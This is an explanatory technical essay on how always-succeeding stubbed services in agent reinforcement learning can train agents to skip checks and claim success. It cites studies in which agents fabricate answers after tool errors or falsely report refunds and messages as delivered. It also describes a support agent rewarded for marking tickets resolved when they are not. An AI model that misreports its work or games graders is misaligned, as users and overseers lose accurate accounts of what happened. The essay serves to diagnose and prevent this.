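# How always-succeeding stubbed services teach AI agents to assume their tools worked

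## Stubbed services and the habits at issue

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, unlike a chatbot, which only writes text. It acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to a program, such as "send this email" or "refund this order". The program runs the request and sends back a return value, usually a few lines of structured text, which becomes part of the agent's input for its next step. Companies use agents for customer support, office work and programming.

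Agents acquire much of their skill by attempting tasks many thousands of times in training, often using tools connected to stand-ins for the real services. The simplest stand-in is the always-succeeding stub, which returns a success message for any call and does nothing else. An agent that practises only against stubs never encounters a failed call, so it may learn to ignore return values, skip checks, and report an action as done just because it made the call. No public experiment seems to isolate this effect. The case for it rests on how training works, what practitioners report, and experiments with already trained agents whose tools fail.

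### One refund, four services

Suppose a support agent is told to refund order 1042 and email the customer. It has three tools: `refund_order`, `send_email`, and `get_order`, which looks up an order. The email depends on the refund, since the agent should write "your refund is on its way" only if the refund call worked. The table shows schematically what the agent gets back from four kinds of service. The middle column shows the same refund call with a mistaken order number that matches no existing order.

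| Service behind the tool | Refund order 1042 | Refund order 1402 (no such order) | Look up order 1042 afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-succeeding stub | `{"status": "ok"}` | `{"status": "ok"}` | `{"status": "ok"}` |
| Stateful mock | `{"status": "ok", "refund_id": "R-1"}` | `{"error": "order not found"}` | `{"order": 1042, "refunded": true}` |
| Model-simulated tool | a plausible receipt | an error, or another plausible receipt | a plausible record, which may or may not show the refund |
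| Live service | a receipt with a status such as `pending` | an error | the current status, which can still change |

When the service is a stub, the agent can't observe any effect of the slip, even by looking up the order. A stubbed look-up tool can return a proper order record, but the record is fixed, so it is the same before and after the refund.

Very little work goes into such a stub. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* documents a simulator in Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, and its example of a fixed success response is `{"status": "ok", "order_id": "ORD-9999"}`. Unless the builder adds a condition on the arguments or lowers the default probability of 1, every call to that tool gets that reply. (The simulator is for evaluation rather than training, and it can equally return a "not found" error for a chosen item or a server error at random.)

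A stateful mock keeps records, so a later read shows an earlier write and an invalid call can fail. Building those records takes work, so builders limit how much of it they do. *ToolSpace* (2026), a pipeline that generates practice environments for agents, creates underlying data only where an environment depends on persistent state, and replays cached results for tools without such state.

The row for model-simulated tools is vague because the reply depends on what information the simulating language model has. It has grounds to reject order 1402 only if its prompt contains the list of orders. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives its simulator a description of the current state and instructs it to check each call before composing a reply. On 161 test calls to tools from an existing benchmark, the simulator matched the true outcome 151 times. But in one example in the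 paper, it returned PASS for a call whose start date was later than its end date. Some model-simulated tools also behave like stateful mocks. ADK's model-written mode, for example, tracks the items that a session has created and returns a "not found" error for any other.

Live services are more complicated than any of these. In *The Refund object*, the payments company Stripe lists the possible statuses of a refund as `pending`, `requires_action`, `succeeded`, `failed` and `canceled`. A refund can also fail after Stripe has issued it, for example if the customer's account is closed, and returning the money can take up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. For payment methods that need the customer's bank details first, `succeeded` means only that Stripe expects the money to arrive. An agent can therefore read the status correctly at the time and still be wrong about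 whether the refund went through.

### Why builders use stand-ins

The most obvious reason to stub a service is the volume of calls. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that attempts a task 16 times with about 10 tool calls per attempt, or about 160 calls. At that rate, one pass over their 15,096 synthetic tasks would take about 2.4 million calls, which a commercial service would bill, throttle or block. Castellani and colleagues also cite access keys, usage quotas and interfaces that change without much notice.

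Safety is another reason to stub services. Without stubs, sixteen practice attempts at the refund task could send one customer up to sixteen emails. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated support agents for a telephony company, ruled out the production tools because of rate limits, the risk of unintended changes to real customer data, and the frequent lack of an isolated test environment.

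Repeatability matters because training compares attempts, and the comparison is only fair if they all start from the same state. Stripe does not allow refunds beyond the original charge, so on a live system the first attempt would refund order 1042 and the other fifteen would have nothing left to refund. Lyu and colleagues have the same concern about their simulator, where an identical call could get a different reply each time. They keep a list of earlier calls and replies for each task so that a repeated call gets a consistent answer.

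Finally, stubs are fast because a local program replies at once. It is hard to do better than a fixed success message on all these counts, and its only shortcoming is that it carries no information. Many builders see the problem. Laskar and colleagues call static responses insufficient because real workflows depend on the user's situation and on what has already happened. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a training environment that injects rate limits and network failures, and the simulator in *Firefly* (2026) returns an explicit error when no recorded call fits, instead of inventing a reply. It is hard to know how common pure stubs remain in unpublished training environments.

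### How reinforcement learning shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final message, is a rollout. *SENTINEL* (2026) writes it as

$$\tau = (x, s_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T, s_T),$$

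where $x$ is the user's request, $s_0$ is the state of the environment at the start, each $a_t$ is a message or tool call by the agent, each $o_t$ is what comes back, and $s_T$ is the state at the end. The notation makes it easy to see what a stub takes away. If stubs stand behind every tool, each tool reply $o_t$ is the same success message, and the records in $s_T$ equal those in $s_0$ whatever the agent does. The grader then has only the agent's own calls and words to go on.

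The agent's score, a single number $R$, is its reward. In Lyu and colleagues' set-up, a language model calculates the fraction of required steps the agent completed and the fraction of required questions it asked the user. It gives a score of zero if the agent did anything on a forbidden list.

A raw score does not say whether an attempt was good for that task, so many current methods compare it with other attempts at the same task. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Lyu and colleagues use, samples a group of $G$ rollouts and computes for each one an advantage, its distance from the group's average:

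$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

(The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores.) Suppose the agent tries the refund task four times. In three rollouts it makes both calls and scores 1; in the other it forgets the email and scores 0. The average is 0.75, so the three complete rollouts each get an advantage of +0.25 and the incomplete one gets −0.75. The algorithm makes the text of the three complete rollouts a little more probable and the text of the incomplete one much less probable. If all four had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

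In the basic form of the method, the advantage applies to the whole rollout. The algorithm does not identify which step earned the score, so it reinforces everything the agent did, including steps that made no difference. Over many groups, an irrelevant quirk appears in both good and bad rollouts and is not consistently reinforced or discouraged. When the service cannot fail, it is hard to see how reading the reply to the refund call could raise the score either, even though reading it seems relevant to the task.

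### Three habits behind one sentence

Suppose the agent ends with "Order 1042 is refunded and I have emailed the customer", but there is no refund. The agent may not have read the return value. It may have read a success message but not verified the outcome with a read-back, a second call that inspects the record. Or it may report actions as done regardless of what it has read. Each of these can occur without the other two, though people tend to group these together as "the agent doesn't check".

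An agent can ignore a tool's return value and still be honest. Suppose a refund call returns "card expired" and the agent ignores it, but the agent always looks up an order before writing to a customer. The look-up shows no refund, so the customer gets an accurate email. An agent that ignores a return value may also make no claim at all. For example, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail.

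Skipping the read-back can be just as harmless. If the refund call returns `failed` and the agent reports that, checking again would add little. If the call returns `pending`, the agent is also accurate when it writes "I have submitted the refund and it is pending".

There is good evidence for the last case, in which an agent reads everything and still reports the wrong thing. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents built on seven open-weight models to count catalogue records through a service with hidden faults, such as an ignored search filter. The software around the agent checked the count for consistency and attached a warning if it failed. The agents still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the warned runs. They had evidently noticed the warning, because their stated confidence fell from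 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, though results varied widely between models. The experiment tested only look-ups, but it is reasonable to infer that agents treat a doubtful refund the same way.

Agents sometimes report success almost automatically. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined published runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which the agent writes a status field when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani left them out of the analysis because their status field carried no information.

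An outside observer cannot always tell the habits apart. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) records agents in simulated physical settings that reported success after making no progress. Such an agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may end episodes with "done" by default, and the paper acknowledges that its interface cannot distinguish the two. For the refund agent, a transcript that includes the return values at least narrows the possibilities. If the refund call returned an error, a missing read-back is not the main problem.

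### Signalled and silent failure

How much each habit matters depends on how the call fails. In a signalled failure, the return value shows that the call failed, so the agent only needs to read it. In a silent failure, the return value indicates success or looks normal, so an agent that reads only the status will miss the failure.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how much an explicit error reduces fabrication. They forced a model to call a look-up tool that never returned a usable value, and counted answers that made up a value, passed on a broken one, or gave a false reason for not answering. Under a typical deployment prompt, the rate was 0.0% when the reply carried `status: error` and 45.3% when it carried `status: ok` around a blacked-out value. The main results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and there is evidence from other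 models that explicit errors help a lot but don't always prevent wrong answers. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four other models on a real file system and found confidently wrong answers in 15.3% of the runs with a permission-denied fault, against 38.3% where the tool returned truncated or otherwise degraded data.

Some of the silent failures in these experiments are harder to detect than others. An agent can see the blacked-out value in Sethi and colleagues' test if it reads past the status field. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, the reply shows no sign of the fault, so an agent can detect it only by making a further query, which for a refund would be the read-back. Dip and colleagues found at least one such fault in 11 of 15 public research services.

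A read-back can also mislead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response channel (what the agent sees) from the effect channel (what happened on the server). The two can differ in either direction. A refund can go through while the connection times out, so the agent sees an error and may issue the refund twice. Some databases take a moment to show a new entry, so a look-up right after a successful refund can return the old record.

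The vocabulary in this literature is inconsistent, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check how each one defines its terms. Dip and colleagues use "silent failure" for a service's reply, while Kaynar and colleagues use it for the agent's confident wrong answer. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tests agents that operate design software, uses it for a run in which the agent produces a valid object and claims to be finished, but the object fails a check. Advani calls the agent's mistaken claim "false success", a term that would also fit a stub's reply.

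A service's false success message is different from an agent's false completion claim, which is the agent's statement that an action was done when it was not. If `refund_order` returns "ok" without refunding anything, and the agent looks up the order and writes that it cannot confirm the refund, only the service's message is false. If the tool returns an error and the agent announces a refund anyway, the agent has made a false completion claim. Advani quotes an airline agent that told a customer a refund of $686 had gone to their card when the database held no record of it. That statement alone does not show whether the service or the agent went wrong.

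## Why checking earns nothing when every call succeeds

A read-back requires one extra call from the refund agent and helps only if the refund has failed. Reinforcement learning makes read-backs more common if they raise the score and less common if they lower it, so whether the agent learns to check depends on how often the practice service fails.

### What a read-back is worth

Say the agent scores 1 if the refund exists at the end of the rollout and 0 if it doesn't, and the refund call fails silently with probability $p$. An agent that never checks then scores $1-p$ on average. An agent that always checks pays a cost $c$ each time, whether or not anything is wrong. If the refund has failed, the read-back reveals this with probability $d$, and a retry then succeeds with probability $r$. Checking therefore rescues a fraction $pdr$ of all rollouts, and the average gain from it is

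$$\text{gain} = p\,d\,r - c.$$

This is positive only when the failure rate is above

$$p^* = \frac{c}{d\,r}.$$

Suppose a check carries a penalty of 0.01, catches 90% of failures ($d = 0.9$), and leads to a retry that works 80% of the time ($r = 0.8$). If the service never fails, checking only adds the penalty, so the gain is −0.01. If the service fails 10% of the time, the gain is 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.01 = +0.062. The break-even failure rate $p^*$ is about 0.014, or one failed refund in 72, so checking can be worthwhile even on a fairly reliable service.

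With stubs behind every tool, the term $pdr$ is zero for two reasons. The grader never records a failed refund, so $p = 0$. The look-up tool returns "ok" whatever has happened, so $d = 0$. If a builder makes the refund tool fail occasionally but leaves the look-up tool stubbed, $p$ rises above zero but $d$ does not, so each read-back still loses 0.01.

The formula ignores false alarms, in which a look-up still shows the old record after a successful refund, so the agent refunds the customer again. If this happens after 5% of successful refunds and the agent loses the whole score each time, the gain from checking at a 10% failure rate drops from 0.062 to 0.017.

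### What group-relative training does with a hundredth of a point

A loss of 0.01 looks too small to matter. In the standard version of GRPO it can matter a great deal, because of the division by the spread of the scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), the division evens out the size of the updates across tasks and makes training more stable.

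Now take eight rollouts of the refund task on a stub. All eight succeed, and four of them pay 0.01 for a read-back. The scores are four 1.00s and four 0.99s, with a mean of 0.995. Every score is 0.005 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.005, and the advantages are +1 for the rollouts that skipped the check and −1 for those that made it. If four rollouts had completed the refund and four had failed outright, the advantages would also have been +1 and −1. The size of the cost cancels out, so a cost of 0.0001 would have almost the same effect. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the effect fades once the cost is about as small as that constant.)

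If checking doesn't lower the score, all eight rollouts score 1 and the model learns nothing about checking from the group. Bay and Yearick describe two variants that treat $\sigma$ differently. DAPO discards groups whose scores are all equal, but it would keep the earlier group, where the scores differ by 0.01. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by $\sigma$, so the advantages in that group are only ±0.005.

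The table shows the average advantage in three such groups. In the third group, a refund fails silently in one of the four rollouts that did not check.

| Group of eight, four of which check | Checkers, with division | Others, with division | Checkers, without division | Others, without division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All refunds work, checks are free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All refunds work, each check costs 0.01 | −1 | +1 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
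| One unchecked refund fails, each check costs 0.01 | +0.36 | −0.36 | +0.12 | −0.12 |

A single failed refund is enough to reverse the sign, but the division also gives too much weight to groups without a failure. If refunds fail independently 10% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, about 59% of these groups end with every refund in place, and each gives the full +1 to skipping the check. Averaged over all groups, rollouts that skip the check then get about 0.98 more after the division than those that check, even though checking raises the average score by 0.062. Under the same assumptions, refunds must fail roughly 26% of the time before the division favors checking, instead of 1.4%. Without the division, the average difference is exactly the 0.062 given by the formula.

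This is an extreme case, because other mistakes also widen the spread. If one rollout forgets the email and scores 0, the 0.01 has little effect. The distortion therefore matters most on tasks the agent has nearly mastered, and stubs make tasks easy to master. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time gets eight successes out of eight in about 66% of groups, and one that succeeds 99% of the time does so in about 92%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the general point that dividing by the spread inflates advantages on tasks whose outcome is almost settled.

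### Where the cost comes from

Length penalties discourage checking most directly, because they take points off for each extra word or call. Builders use them to keep agents fast and cheap to run, but an agent also loses points for a read-back, the extra call that confirms a change was made.

Limits on turns and on context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) have a similar effect, though less evenly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained small customer-service agents with a limit of 16 agent turns on one benchmark and 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per rollout on another. A limit doesn't affect the score until a rollout hits it, and then the whole task may be lost. If an extra look-up pushes one rollout in a hundred over the limit, it lowers the average score by 0.01. In one set of training runs on the 16-turn benchmark, 27–41% of dialogues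 without a repeated call ran out of turns, compared with 77–84% of those with one. Most groups will show no difference and occasionally a rollout will score 0, whereas in the example the scores were 1.00 and 0.99.

Discounting also penalizes checking, because it makes a success worth less the longer it takes. In Bao and colleagues' own method, part of the training signal shrinks by 5% with each further turn. On that part alone, a read-back reduces the signal by about 0.05, which raises the break-even failure rate to about 7% with the same $d$ and $r$ as before.

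Checking can be at a disadvantage even without a penalty or a limit. The GRPO objective in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two rollouts succeed and get the same positive advantage, each word of the shorter one is reinforced more strongly, and the shorter one is usually the one that didn't check. Dr. GRPO changes this part of the formula as well.

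### Three habits on a service that cannot fail

Reading a return value takes almost no extra work, because the text is already in the agent's input. This makes $c$ in the formula close to zero, so even rare failures would make reading worthwhile. But a stub's reply never varies, so an agent that reads "ok" and continues behaves just like one that continues regardless. No grader can distinguish the two, so training neither rewards nor punishes reading. On one of their benchmarks, Bao and colleagues subtract 0.05 for every tool call that returns an error, but a penalty like that never applies when every call succeeds.

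Recovery is different because the agent never practises correcting an order number, waiting before a retry or telling the customer that the refund did not work. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of text that the agent has produced, and with a stub that always succeeds, the agent never produces the text that should follow an error. Whatever it does after its first real error comes from earlier training or carries over from situations that it did practise.

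Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes this problem in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guest post on the Latent Space site. She lists faults she has seen in training harnesses, the simulated software in which an agent practises. One is a harness that silently returns a default value when a call takes too long, instead of raising an error. The model then learns, she writes, that certain actions "always succeed instantly", and it never learns to retry.

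Auriel W bases this on reading thousands of trajectories (records of rollouts) over five years. She gives no counts, names no model or environment, and does not compare agents trained with and without the fault. Her account is good evidence that such harnesses exist and that an experienced reader blames them for missing retries, but it doesn't measure the effect. Whether agents learn the lesson she describes also depends on the grader. If the timed-out call had no effect and the grader detected this, rollouts that ignored the time-out would lose points, and the agent would have a reason to check.

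Her post also describes the reverse fault, in which a bug makes a mock sales system return old records. The agent acts sensibly on them, loses points, and learns to avoid the correct workflow. This is the false-alarm problem again, and an unreliable look-up can teach an agent to stop using look-ups.

The last of the habits is reporting actions as done. On a stub, "Order 1042 is refunded and I have emailed the customer" is the right closing message every time, as far as the grader can tell. A more cautious message, such as "I could not confirm the refund", is never more accurate, and a grader that wants a completed task may score it lower. Training therefore makes the confident ending more likely, and nothing in the rollout ever contradicts it. (A grader can score honest reports separately, but it needs cases where the honest report is that the action failed.)

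Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents that do notice errors. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places, prices and distances, and scored it mostly on whether its answers were correct. Its practice tools returned basic error codes, so they were not pure stubs, but every training question had an answer. In the test, a tool the agent needed returned a fatal error, and no other tool could replace it. The agent often acknowledged the problem, with remarks like "It seems the tool is not available", and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that it learned to answer no matter what because the rewards were based on the assumption that every problem was solvable. They did not test that explanation separately, but it fits the argument about "done" well.

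### Paying for calls that would have failed

So far the grader has scored rollouts by whether the refund exists. It can't do that with a stub, and the obvious substitute is call-log grading, which scores a rollout by the calls the agent made. The refund agent gets full marks for calling `refund_order` with order 1042 and then `send_email`. On a live service, the refund might fail because the order has already been refunded in full, but the grader would still reward the call.

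The $p$ in the formula is the probability of a failure that lowers the agent's score. Under call-log grading, that probability is zero however the service behaves. So if a builder replaces the stub with a stateful mock but keeps the old grader, a read-back still lowers the score by 0.01.

This combination may be worse for honesty than a pure stub. Suppose the mock returns "order already refunded in full", and the agent tells the customer that a new refund is on its way. The log contains the required calls, so the rollout scores 1, and the algorithm reinforces a false statement that the agent made after receiving the error. A pure stub can't teach this because it never returns an error. Call-log grading may also discourage checking. If the grader deducts points for calls outside an expected list, it penalises the look-up directly, and perhaps the retry too.

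Auriel W's "False Resolution" shows that grading a record is not always enough. In her example, the harness rewards a support agent when a ticket's status changes from open to resolved, so the agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. The status is a record, but the agent's own call sets it, so rewarding the status is much the same as rewarding the call.

### Never taught or trained away

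An agent that doesn't check may never have learned to, or it may have lost the habit in training. In the first case, it checks about as often after training as before, and in the second, it checks less often. The derivation predicts little change in how often the agent reads return values, because training on stubs neither encourages nor discourages it. It predicts a decline in read-backs that lower the reward. Recovery is harder to predict, because behaviour that the agent never practises can still change when training alters related behaviour.

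The closest controlled evidence that training can stop an agent from checking involves confirming with users rather than verifying tool results. Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on retail customer-service tasks with a simulated user whose replies always arrived complete. The reward depended only on the final database, so asking the customer to confirm earned nothing in itself. After training, they tested the agent with the customer's "yes" replaced by "[inaudible]". The untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time.

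The parallel with a stub is close, because the channel never fails in training and the agent stops making sure when the channel does fail. A "yes" was never lost in that training, so the agent's behaviour changed in a situation it had not practised. But a customer's confirmation isn't a return value, and this is a side observation in an appendix, from one training run of one small model.

Lv and colleagues saw a similar loss in tool use with a different training method. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model to imitate demonstrations in which every tool call had worked. Like an always-succeeding stub, these demonstrations never showed the model a failed call. Before fine-tuning, the model declined to answer in 12.2% of the cases with a fatal error. After 200 steps it declined in 0.3%, and at later checkpoints in no more than 0.2%. In the case studies, the fine-tuned agent treated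 the error as a normal return value. Refusals returned when the researchers added examples of unrecoverable errors.

The agent that Lv and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning handled explicit errors better. But when a tool returned an empty value without warning, both agents coped worse the longer they had trained. The researchers hypothesize that clean demonstrations condition a model to disregard feedback. The two agents differed in both training data and method, so it is hard to separate the effect of the clean data from that of the method.

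### What can keep an agent checking

The derivation unrealistically treats the practice service as the only influence on the agent. Agents start from models trained on huge amounts of text, including plenty of code that handles errors, and some of that carries over. Under every prompt Sethi and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in at most 1.2% of cases where the reply reported a server error or a time-out. Nobody outside Google knows what services that model trained on, but it still reads explicit errors. The case against stubs is therefore weakest for ignored return values and stronger for missing read-backs. Some habits are also too rare at the start for there to be much to preserve. Lv and colleagues' model declined to answer only 12.2% of the time before any fine-tuning.

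Including other environments in the training mix can also make checking worthwhile. If a share $s$ of the tasks use a service that fails 10% of the time, and the rest use stubs, the average gain from a read-back is $0.072s - 0.01$, which is positive when $s$ is above about 14%. This assumes that the agent can't tell the environments apart. If the stubs are easy to recognise, perhaps because every order they return has the number ORD-9999, the agent can learn to check only when it isn't using a stub. Whether it then checks on a live service depends on which training environment that service resembles.

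Many training set-ups also include a KL penalty, which takes points off as the agent's behaviour drifts from that of the starting model. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and there is no division by the spread, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of checking by $e^{-c/\beta}$. When checking loses no points, the odds do not change, so the penalty protects habits that don't lower the score. With $c = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.005$, the weight that Bao and colleagues used, the factor is about 0.14. An agent that used to check half the time would then check about 12% of the time, or 45% if the weight were ten times larger. Division by the spread makes the pressure much stronger, so a weight of 0.005 gives almost no protection. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the agent stopped asking a second time despite the penalty. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many builders don't use a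 KL penalty.

The choice of tasks also matters. Before training a coding agent, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) removed every task that the model solved in all four of its attempts (*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*). A similar filter would drop many stubbed tasks, including the unanimous groups in which a small penalty does the most damage. It works better than discarding groups with equal scores because it depends on whether the task succeeded and ignores the 0.01 penalty.

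Some evidence also suggests that small rewards often do nothing. Bao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for moves that repaired a gap in the conversation, such as asking for missing information, and continued training for 40 steps. The agent made such moves no more often than before. The bonus gave a signal that differed from the task score in only 6.6% of groups, and in a stricter version the figure was 1.9%. This suggests that a penalty of 0.01 would have little effect on tasks that the agent often fails. It doesn't contradict the group example, because nothing else varied there.

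Checking can also decline where failures are common. Tang and colleagues' agent repaired real software, and a repair scored 1 only if it passed the task's tests, so a bad repair earned nothing. Yet in one of their set-ups the agent ran fewer tests during its second pass through the training tasks, although it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. They trained each configuration only once, and the cause is unclear. The agent may have made fewer mistakes as it improved, which would lower $p$ and make each test run worth less. Training may also favour shorter attempts whatever the service does. An agent that skips its checks therefore did not necessarily train on stubs.

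## How to find services that cannot fail in a training environment

Reading back a write can raise an agent's score only if writes sometimes fail, a look-up can reveal the failure, and the failure lowers the score. A builder or reviewer can test an environment for all three conditions without training anything, using a few deliberately bad calls, a batch of stored rollouts and two temporary changes to the environment.

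### Calls that ought to fail

The inspector starts by listing every tool that changes a record or sends something to someone. Tool names are a poor guide, since a tool called `check_eligibility` may also open a case. Next to each tool, the inspector notes which record it should change and which other tool, if any, reads that record. In the refund environment, `refund_order` changes the order and `get_order` reads it. `send_email` should add a message to an outbox, but the agent has no tool that reads the outbox, so it can't verify that the email was sent.

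Each writing tool then gets three calls that the live service would refuse:

- **A nonexistent record**, such as a refund for order 1402. If the call succeeds, the service doesn't look up its arguments.
- **A forbidden action on a real record**, such as a $500 refund on a $40 order. If this succeeds where the call about order 1402 failed, the service has records but no rules about what may happen to them.
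- **A duplicate** of a call that has already gone through. If the records then show two refunds, the service ignores its own history.

Many tools sit behind a validator that checks only the form of a call. The validator will reject a call with a missing or misspelled argument even when the service behind it is a stub, so the resulting error doesn't show that the service itself can fail.

The inspector also has to know how the live service behaves, because success is sometimes the right reply. Mail servers often accept a message to an address that doesn't exist and report the bounce later. Some payment services answer a repeated refund request with the original receipt, so that a retry after a dropped connection doesn't refund the customer twice. A success reply to the duplicate request is correct if the records contain only one refund.

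### Writing and reading back

Next, the inspector issues a valid refund and calls `get_order` before and after it. If the two replies are the same, either the write did nothing or the look-up returns a fixed record. The inspector can find out which by checking the database directly. If the database shows the refund and `get_order` doesn't, every read-back in training will wrongly indicate that the write failed, and the agent will learn to avoid read-backs.

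It also helps to test the look-up by itself, with two different orders and one that doesn't exist. If all three replies are identical, the look-up is a stub, and it doesn't matter how realistic the refund tool is.

An environment can pass all of these tests and still make read-backs useless. If every valid refund takes effect, the agent never finds out anything new by looking one up.

### Counting replies in stored rollouts

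Stored rollouts show how often calls fail. For each tool, the inspector replaces order numbers, dates and amounts in the replies with placeholders, because otherwise every receipt would look different, and then counts the distinct replies. A single distinct reply across thousands of calls strongly suggests a stub.

The share of replies that report an error is harder to interpret, so the deliberately bad calls come first. A competent agent makes few bad calls, so even a strict mock may return errors only 1% of the time, and that share may fall during training.

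To find failures that a service doesn't signal with an error reply, the inspector compares each success reply with the records at the end of the rollout and counts the writes that are missing. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, read-backs broke even when about 1.4% of refunds failed silently. If none of 215 independent refunds failed silently, the inspector can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.4%. Refunds from sixteen rollouts of the same task are not independent, though, because the rollouts usually make the same call against the same records.

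### Testing the grader

The inspector tests whether the grader detects a failed write by replaying the calls from a stored rollout that earned full marks. In the replay, `refund_order` returns its usual receipt but doesn't change the records. The score should drop. If it stays the same, the grader is relying on the call or on the agent's message. The inspector has to disable one write at a time, because a grader may check the refund but not the email. If a language model does part of the grading, the inspector needs several replays to tell a real drop from noise.

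The other test uses a scripted agent that makes no tool calls and only says "done". Its score shows how much credit the grader gives for the claim alone. Even a small score can matter under the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the refund task is too hard for the agent at this stage, and in a group of eight rollouts, seven admit failure and score 0 while one falsely claims success and scores 0.2. The false claim gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.

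### The procedure on the refund environment

Here are invented but typical results for a refund environment whose builder put some work into the refund tool and none into the email tool. The grader gives 0.8 for making the two correct calls and 0.2 for a closing message that confirms the refund.

| Test | `refund_order` | `send_email` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent record | "order not found" | `ok` |
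| Forbidden action | receipt for $500 on a $40 order | `ok`, to a customer who has opted out |
| Duplicate | second receipt, two refunds on record | `ok` |
| Records after a valid call | refund appears in `get_order` | outbox is empty |
| Distinct replies in 2,000 stored calls | 2 | 1 |
| Replies that report an error | 1.5% | 0% |
| Success replies with no matching record | 0% | 100% |
| Score when the write does nothing | 1 (unchanged) | 1 (unchanged) |

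The scripted "done" agent scores 0.2.

The refund tool keeps records but enforces almost no rules. Its errors come from wrong order numbers, so the agent has some reason to read return values but no reason to look up the record afterward to confirm the refund. The email tool is a stub. In a sense, every email in the stored rollouts failed silently, but the grader doesn't check the outbox, so those failures didn't lower the agent's score.

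The two unchanged scores are the most useful result in the table because they show that read-backs would not raise the score here with better mocks alone. The builder also has to change the grader. The 0.2 for "done" is a separate fault in the grader and needs its own fix.

### What published environments do

Some builders check their mock services against the real ones. For *CLAWSBENCH*, a benchmark for office agents, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. They recorded 169 requests and replies from real accounts and compared the mocks' replies with them, including the side effects of writes. They found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 oddities in the real services.

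One kind of bug was a mock that changed its records incorrectly after a write. In the most frequent kind, the mock returned the whole record after a write, while the real service returns only a few fields. This seemingly harmless difference lets the agent see the updated record without looking it up. An agent trained on such a mock could reasonably learn that it never needs a separate look-up, even though it does need one on the real service.

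*CLAWSBENCH* grades by comparing the database before and after the task, so a write that did nothing would lower the score. On its safety tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 0. Its mocks can also expose mistakes by returning errors where a stub would accept the call. Two of the agents tried to post to a Slack channel, got the error `channel_not_found`, posted the message to Slackbot instead and reported that they had delivered it. However, the mocks leave out rate limits, delays and simultaneous users, so they still fail less often than the services they copy.

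*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds failures at random. It automatically generates training and evaluation environments from a plain description of the task. The mock services hold data in memory, log every call, and disturb 25% of calls. According to one appendix, all of these disturbances are error codes, for too many requests or a server fault. According to another, 30% of them are successful replies that arrive two to four seconds late, which would put the actual error rate at 17.5%.

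Both rates are far above zero, but every one of these failures returns an explicit error. An agent counts as recovering if it successfully repeats the same action within the next five log entries, and every model and agent framework scored 100.0 on this measure. The errors therefore test whether an agent retries after being told that an action failed, and give it no reason to check a write that seemed to work.

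*ClawEnvKit* describes its scoring rules in enough detail to work out the results of both grader tests without running them. One example task asks the agent to email the outside guests of the week's meetings. The grader gives 15% of the completion score for calling `send_email`, 25% for two other calls, and 20% for naming the right events and guests in the final report. A language model given a summary of the call log scores the remaining 40%. The grader never checks a mailbox, so the score should stay the same if `send_email` returned its usual reply but sent nothing. Because the grader does check the call log, the agent can't earn the 15% for `send_email` without calling it.

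An agent that only says "done" would score 0.28 on a task that asks for a report on a to-do list, even if the judge gave it nothing. The total score is 80% completion and 20% recovery from errors, and it falls to zero if the agent breaks a safety rule. An agent that makes no calls meets no errors, so it gets full marks for recovery by default, which adds 0.20. It also earns 10% of the completion score for not using the word "deleted", which adds 0.08.

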